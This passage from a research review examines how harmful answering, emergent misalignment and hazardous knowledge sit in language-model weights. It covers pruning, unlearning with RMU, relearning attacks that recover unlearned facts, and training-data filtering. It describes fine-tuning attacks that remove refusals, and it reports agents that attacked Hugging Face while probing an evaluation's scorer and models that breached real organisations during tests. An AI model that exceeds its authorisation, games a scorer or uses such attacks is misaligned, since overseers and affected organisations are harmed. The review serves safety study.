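The researchers also checked that the choice of weights mattered. Removing random weights, matched to the selected ones in number and size within every weight matrix, had almost no effect on harmful answers or other abilities. Removing the weights ranked just below the selected ones did reduce harmful answers, but by less, especially under strong attacks and in the Qwen models. The ranking is therefore informative about harmful answers, but there is no sharp boundary between the top-ranked weights and those just below them.

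### Factual recall could not be separated

As a control, Orgad and colleagues tested whether the method could isolate any ability at all. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, to find the weights that contributed most to the models' answers. They then pruned many different amounts of these weights in the same way.

In all three models, removing factual recall also reduced harmful answers, roughly in proportion to the drop in factual accuracy. Pruning the weights for harmful answers, however, greatly reduced those answers with little loss of factual recall. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell only from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen model.

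The simplest reading is that harmful answers depend on the same general mechanisms as factual recall, plus a small set of weights that factual recall hardly needs. This reading fits the evidence from patching and editing that recall involves many parts of a model. It is also a reason not to treat the pruned weights as a store of dangerous facts.

However, the control compares a single type of behaviour, harmful answering, with 1,000 questions about unrelated facts. Weights that support facts about a single subject might be easier to isolate, so the control does not show whether hazardous knowledge could be removed from a model, which is the aim of unlearning.

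### How the separation grows during training

Orgad and colleagues think that safety training itself makes harmful answering separable, an effect they call mechanistic compression. They compared six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that they achieved while losing no more than 10 percentage points on TriviaQA:

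| Latest stage of training | Beginning of answer supplied | Refusal disabled as well |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect shrank when the researchers disabled refusal. From the DPO stage onwards, most of the reduction remained even with refusal disabled. A loss of 10 points is large for these models, which answered only 33–45% of the questions correctly before pruning. When the loss was limited to 5 points, pruning with refusal disabled still reduced harmful answers by 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning.

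Results from other models support the connection with safety training. Mistral 7B Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, showed only a 39.7% reduction with refusal disabled and the 10-point limit. In pretrained Qwen models, harmful answers could already be separated from general ability to some extent, but these models also refused some requests, possibly because their pretraining data included examples of refusal. Separation also depended on model size. In the Qwen family, it failed at 1.5 billion parameters and succeeded at 7 billion only with a significant loss of general ability.

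These comparisons don't isolate safety training as the cause, because each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of other kinds. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the cause would require a controlled experiment, and that they cannot tell whether DPO in particular is responsible. They also note that *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* found no cleanly separable safety subspaces in the weights. Both results may be correct, because that paper looked for whole directions in weight space, while Orgad and colleagues removed individual weights.

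The finding is compatible with toxic value vectors surviving DPO, because small changes spread across a model could alter which weights a harmful answer depends on without erasing the stored information. Nobody has yet applied both analyses to the same model.

### Recognising harm without producing it

If the pruned weights held the model's knowledge about harmful subjects, removing them should also make the model worse at recognising and explaining harm. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the models whether a request was harmful and, separately, why. When a pruned model would otherwise have refused to answer, they began its reply with a neutral or expected opening.

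| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests correctly identified | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Refusals to explain, with no beginning supplied | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

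After pruning, the models kept most of their ability to explain and recognise harm, but Llama wrongly called nearly a third of the harmless requests harmful. Without help, both pruned models refused almost every request for an explanation, so anyone using them normally would rarely see the ability that remained in the weights.

Refusal and harmful answers could be disabled separately. Disabling the weights for refusal increased harmful answers, while pruning the weights for harmful answers left the models able to refuse. The two sets of weights also seem to be distributed differently across layers. Removing refusal-related weights from only five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal about as well as removing them from the whole model. Disabling harmful answers required pruning at least half of the layers in Llama, and no half was enough in either Qwen model. This comparison is uneven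 because the method for refusal removed thousands of times as many weights, so even a few layers contained many of them. Still, it supports the idea that refusal can act as a single check on abilities that are spread across more of the model.

The researchers tested whether pruning had erased knowledge by fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful requests with compliant answers. This largely restored harmful answers, according to the main text, though the appendix describes the recovery as partial. Thirty examples cannot teach a model everything it needs to answer new requests about malware, privacy violations and physical harm, so much of the relevant knowledge must have survived.

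However, the recovered answers were often less useful. After the models were given the beginning of an answer, a second judge rated how useful the rest would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median score was 9 for fine-tuned models without pruning, while the pruned models received more scores between 1 and 4. Some of their answers had the right headings and vocabulary but no practical details. For example, when asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, pruned Llama gave it a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned version described its features. The experiment does not show whether the missing details are still in the weights but hard to recall, or whether pruning destroyed some of them.

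The pruned models also became overcautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the smaller one apologised first in 73.0% of cases and the larger one in 45.9%. Among the standard benchmarks, scores fell most on instruction following. Orgad and colleagues describe their results as insight into how models work and say the method is not ready to use as a defence.

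### Harm without a harmful request

A model can also give a harmful answer to a harmless question. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues later linked this effect to "persona features", which are features in the model's activations that different kinds of narrow fine-tuning share.

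Orgad and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment also depends on a small set of weights. They used three sets of examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. For each set, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer another 1,000 prompts. They used these answers to score the weights, then went back to the original model, pruned it and repeated the fine-tuning.

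They then asked each model eight open-ended questions and counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice suggested street racing to a bored user, while the pruned version suggested imagining big life changes.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and for every subject. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on, so pruning mainly affected how far the behaviour spread. Pruning weights selected with one subject usually also reduced emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on another. Pruning also had some drawbacks, including a significant drop in coding ability in one Qwen model.

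Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less, so emergent misalignment seems to involve a different set of weights. Complying with harmful requests and giving harmful advice unprompted therefore appear to be at least partly separate problems.

Because the researchers removed the weights before the narrow fine-tuning, the spread of bad behaviour must depend partly on something the original model already had. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions beforehand. They also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test prompts in similar directions. Neither result shows that a stored fact causes the behaviour. Suggesting street racing requires no hazardous knowledge,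 and the model presumably already knew about it before fine-tuning.

In 2026, AI agents also took harmful actions that their developers had not authorised. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Its investigation suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Such attacks require technical knowledge, but an agent with that knowledge can still stay within its authorisation. None of the studies cited here traces these incidents to the recall of particular facts or examines whether emergent misalignment played a part.

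## Removing hazardous knowledge by unlearning or by filtering training data

If a jailbreak is dangerous because the model retains hazardous knowledge, a model without that knowledge should be fairly harmless even when it complies, because its answers would be vague or wrong. Researchers have tried to produce such models by unlearning, which is meant to remove the knowledge from a trained model, and by filtering, which keeps it out of the training data. Unlearning has turned out to be harder to achieve and to verify than the first results suggested.

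### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. To avoid publishing anything truly dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about neighbouring or preparatory knowledge. They also held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

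The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), is designed to make the model's activations useless on hazardous text and leave them unchanged on other text. It needs a frozen copy of the original model, a forget set, such as research papers related to the biology questions, and a retain set, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text.

1. The developer picks a layer and a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout.
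2. The model processes text from the forget set. The forget loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from c·u, where the number c sets the length of the target.
3. The model and the frozen copy both process text from the retain set. The retain loss measures how far apart their activations are.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights of the chosen layer and the two layers below it to reduce both losses, then repeats the process with new text.

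The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_{\text{new}}-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

where the averages run over all tokens and α sets how strongly to protect other abilities. Suppose the activation for a token in a virology paper is (1, 2), u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10. The target is (6, 8), and the forget loss for this token is 5² + 6² = 61. Training pushes the activation towards the target, which is more than four times as long as the original vector and has nothing to do with virology. Li and colleagues found that later layers have difficulty processing such long vectors.

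They applied RMU to three open models, for biology and cybersecurity only. MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, shows how much general ability remained:

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

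The best of three older methods only reduced Zephyr's biology score to 43.8%, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. But RMU was not very precise. It sharply lowered scores on the MMLU questions about virology and computer security, even though these questions cover introductory material.

Li and colleagues argued that unlearning counters jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets past the refusal would still get no useful knowledge from the model. As evidence, they reported that linear probes could barely recover the answers from the unlearned models' activations. They also tested an algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes. It broke the original Yi model in under 50 steps, but still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps on a model treated with an early version of the method. The suffix test used only one question from each field.

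Neither result shows that the knowledge is gone. Probes read only activations, which RMU changes by design. RMU also leaves every layer above the chosen one untouched, so whatever those layers store remains. Later in 2024, Nathaniel Li, the benchmark paper's first author, and other colleagues used handwritten jailbreaks to get hazardous information out of RMU models (noted in Deeb and Roger, 2024, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*).

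Researchers still compare new methods with RMU on these benchmarks. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU for two models. We would expect a low WMDP score whether a method deletes the knowledge or suppresses it.

### Testing for deletion

Deeb and Roger started from a strict definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has really deleted this fact, the resulting weights should be no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same procedure. In terms of information theory, the mutual information between the correct answer Y and the weights after unlearning must be zero:

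$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they designed an attack that estimates it. They collected facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and made the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. This fine-tuning can't teach the model the test facts, so if the model gets them right, they must still have been in the weights, and fine-tuning only reversed a general tendency to withhold or garble them.

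The measure of success is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

with both accuracies taken on the test facts. Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B and three methods. One was RMU, another raised the model's loss on the facts, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, including a selection of WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. Making the unlearning stronger did not help much. Even when RMU was so strong that it ruined the model's other knowledge, most of the facts came back.

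The 88% figure slightly overstates the attack's success because the formula doesn't subtract correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned one recovers to 53%, the recovery rate is 88%, but only 80% of the accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing has returned. Deeb and Roger also reported the best result over several learning rates and training lengths, which is reasonable for an attacker but raises the numbers. Neither point changes the conclusion that most of the information had survived.

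To check that the fine-tuning was not teaching the model how to guess, Deeb and Roger ran it on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, and accuracy reached only 31.2%. When a model had learned such birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing alone gives a rate of about 25% if the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods had apparently removed most of what fine-tuning had added. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo, much as the wrapper account of Jain and colleagues suggests. Experiments that unlearn freshly taught facts may therefore overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from pretraining.

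They also built a model designed to retain the facts it had supposedly unlearned. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. The attack can still miss hidden knowledge, because if a model suppressed each fact in a different place, relearning some of them might not restore the rest. Low recovery is therefore only weak evidence that the facts were deleted, although high recovery is good evidence that they are still stored.

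### Relearning without the forgotten facts

An attacker may not need examples of the forgotten material to recover it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered unlearned content after fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain it, and identifies syntax as the main cause. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a proposed defence is to paraphrase the forget set so that unlearning does not depend on one sentence pattern. For a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, such recovery is more worrying than a deliberate attack because an ordinary customer could cause it by accident.

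In simple networks, fine-tuning on unrelated material seems to restore erased knowledge by undoing the erasure, rather than by randomly disturbing weights in a fragile state. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in networks that had learned logical clauses. It erased one clause, fine-tuned on unrelated ones, and compared how the weights moved in the two steps. The weights consistently moved along the same line in both, which random drift would not explain. However, these networks are far simpler than a language model, and a logical clause is not much like a fact about virology.

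Some studies measure how quickly knowledge returns instead of how much returns. Speed is harder to interpret because a model can also learn the material from scratch. *When Forgotten Facts Return* accounts for this by retraining a model without the forgotten facts, giving it the same fine-tuning, and counting only the unlearned model's recovery beyond the retrained model's score. The paper studies vector representations of fact databases, not language models.

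Slow relearning can also mislead, because strongly suppressed knowledge can take as long to relearn as deleted knowledge, or longer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules, and measured how many steps the networks needed to relearn those rules. Relearning took longer after longer fine-tuning. For rules at the lowest level of the grammar, a fine-tuned network needed more steps than a new network with random weights, because it first had to undo the suppression.

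Newer methods do slow relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned an unlearned Llama 2 on the facts it was supposed to have lost. The model regained them more slowly than after several older methods, but still resisted relearning less than a model retrained without them. The test used TOFU, a collection of fictitious facts, so Deeb and Roger's warning about freshly taught material may apply here too.

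### Does localisation improve unlearning?

If researchers knew which weights held the hazardous knowledge, they could in principle change only those. But in work on model editing, Hase and colleagues found that tracing where a model stores a fact hardly helped in choosing the best layer to edit, and the evidence from unlearning is similarly discouraging.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) suppressed a memorised secret by editing different parts of a model, then retrained the model on the secret and counted the steps until it produced the secret with a probability above 90%. This took one step after an edit to the value matrix in attention, two after an edit to the embeddings (the initial token vectors), and three after an edit to the feed-forward block, alone or together with the value matrix. The unedited model needed two steps. Fast recovery doesn't prove that the secret was still stored,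 because the retraining supplied it, but no choice of component made the secret much harder to restore. Fine-tuning on background text that never mentioned the secret did not undo the suppression, unlike in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, so whether harmless data restores suppressed knowledge seems to depend on the case.

Confining the change to a small part of the model may even be a disadvantage. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used a test like Deeb and Roger's, retraining Gemma 2 2B on paragraphs that discussed 18 unlearned concepts but did not contain the answers to the test questions. It tried a training technique meant to make unlearning harder to reverse. For RMU and another method, CRISP, the technique changed accuracy after relearning by only about one percentage point. The paper's explanation, based on earlier work by Fan and colleagues, is that the technique helps more when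 unlearning can change more of the model's parameters. RMU changes a few neighbouring layers, and CRISP trains only a small set of added weights.

The direction of the change may matter more than its location. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly pushes activations along their principal directions, the ones in which they vary most, and that such changes are easy to reverse. Its variant first removes these directions from the activation with a projection P and applies the forget loss to what is left:

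$$\lVert P\,h_{\text{new}}-c\,u\rVert^2$$

The pressure to forget then acts on the minor directions, which the paper considers more robust.

Overlap between representations is another obstacle. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, compared the internal vectors for people, brands and other entities in two families of language models. Removing one entity also damaged the model's knowledge of others with strongly overlapping vectors, even when the entities had no obvious connection in meaning. The usual checks missed this damage because they covered only the entities targeted for removal. This is more direct evidence of interference in language models than the image-classifier experiments provide, but it concerns lost knowledge rather than lost refusals.

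It also suggests why hazardous knowledge is hard to remove without affecting other abilities. Orgad and colleagues could not remove factual recall without also reducing harmful answers, and RMU removed introductory virology along with the biology it targeted. A model trained in the ordinary way may have no small set of weights that holds only the dangerous facts.

### Models that never saw the material

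A model that was never trained on text about a subject has no knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models had the same design, but the researchers removed different amounts of text about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and dangerous uses) from their training data.

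The filter uses a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents related to the WMDP biology questions. In the first stage, a simple program searches each training document for these terms and keeps more than 90% of the documents without further review. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, selects which of the rest to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the program flagged, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Much of this text must have been harmless, because the researchers deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little.

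In 2024, Deeb and Roger dismissed filtering as impractical because the datasets are so large and pretraining would have to be repeated. O'Brien and colleagues later showed that running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but a developer still has to train a new model to benefit from filtering.

The filtered models did about as poorly on WMDP biology questions as models with the best safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The difference was larger when they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted substantially for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while other safeguards generally fail within a few hundred steps.

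This comparison is the best available evidence that ordinary safeguards leave the knowledge in the model. The filtered models did not learn this biology within a few hundred training steps, so other models that recover it that quickly must be relying largely on what they stored in pretraining. The comparison also shows how much stored knowledge helps an attacker. Three hundred million tokens are only about 0.05% of the pretraining text, but far more than an attacker needs to remove a model's refusals.

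Without filtering, the most capable models O'Brien and colleagues tested scored only about 50% on the biology questions, so there was less knowledge to prevent than in a leading commercial model. A more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from general biology. The models had no formal training to follow instructions, so the results don't show how a chat assistant built on filtered data would respond to a jailbreak.

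Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant material into the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, complemented filtering here. It trains a model so that its activations on harmful text, including text in the prompt, become orthogonal to the original ones, which disrupts how the model processes that text. But none of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects a model with web access less than one that has to answer from its weights alone.

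Filtering is likely to be less effective against insults, threats or bad financial advice, because a developer can't prevent them by removing a small body of text.

### Compliance and accuracy

These experiments change what a jailbreak can obtain, while refusal training changes how often the model answers. For a question with a correct answer, one can write

$$P(\text{useful answer})=P(\text{complies})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{complies})$$

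Suppose a jailbreak raises a model's compliance with hazardous questions from 2% to 90%. If the model answers 70% of these questions correctly when it complies, the share of useful answers rises from 1.4% to 63%. If removing the knowledge has cut that accuracy to 5%, the same jailbreak raises the share to only 4.5%. The jailbreak's measured success rate would be 90% for both models if an evaluation counted only compliance.

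Most studies of jailbreaks, including that of Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, measure only the first factor or something close to it. WMDP comes closer to measuring the second factor, because a model has to pick the correct option, but it doesn't use a jailbreak. An attack could lower accuracy, for example by making the model decode a disguised request or reply in an unnatural form. Measuring this effect requires asking the same questions with and without the attack and checking the answers against known solutions.

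Multiple-choice accuracy is also a limited measure of danger. Li, Pan and colleagues treat a low WMDP score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help, but they don't treat a high score as proof that it could help. The model may know each fact and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

### Traces behind matched refusals

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily their safety training comes undone. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, gave Qwen1.5 models of three sizes two different histories. One version received only safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to comply with 1,000 harmful requests and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions complied with less than 0.5% of the requests in a standard collection. The researchers then trained both on harmful examples and measured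 compliance again, averaged over three training runs:

| Model | History | Before | After 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Safety training only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| | Harmful training first | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | Safety training only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| | Harmful training first | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | Safety training only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
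| | Harmful training first | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

Models with earlier harmful training relapsed faster at first, most clearly at 4 billion parameters. This gap had almost disappeared by 1,000 examples. In the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was smaller than the variation between runs. The early and late harmful training drew on the same set of 1,000 requests, so part of the faster relapse may come from relearning familiar text.

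Yang and colleagues wanted to detect the difference before any such relapse. While a model was writing a safe answer, they converted its intermediate activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model judged which of these named a harmful goal or a means to it. Models with the harmful history had more such tokens on average, and the gap was largest in the middle and later layers. In one example, the 4-billion-parameter model refused a request while "phishing" was among its highest-scoring tokens. After 200 harmful examples, it complied with the same request and used the word.

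The differences are small, roughly 0.07 to 0.11 extra tokens per list of 20. They also depend partly on the method, since there was no gap in the smallest model when activations were converted into words in a simpler way. In the 7-billion-parameter model, there were slightly fewer dangerous tokens after the harmful history for two of the eight types of harm, including cyber abuse. The two histories differ in length as well as content, so some of the effect could come from the additional training.

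It is also unclear what the tokens mean. The judge had only the request and a single word to decide whether the word was part of a harmful plan or of recognising a hazard. A model has to represent phishing to recognise a request for it, so the same word could contribute to a refusal. A model can also represent the word without storing the knowledge needed to carry out the crime. The method may give developers an early warning that a model's refusals are fragile, but it does not measure how much hazardous knowledge the model has stored.
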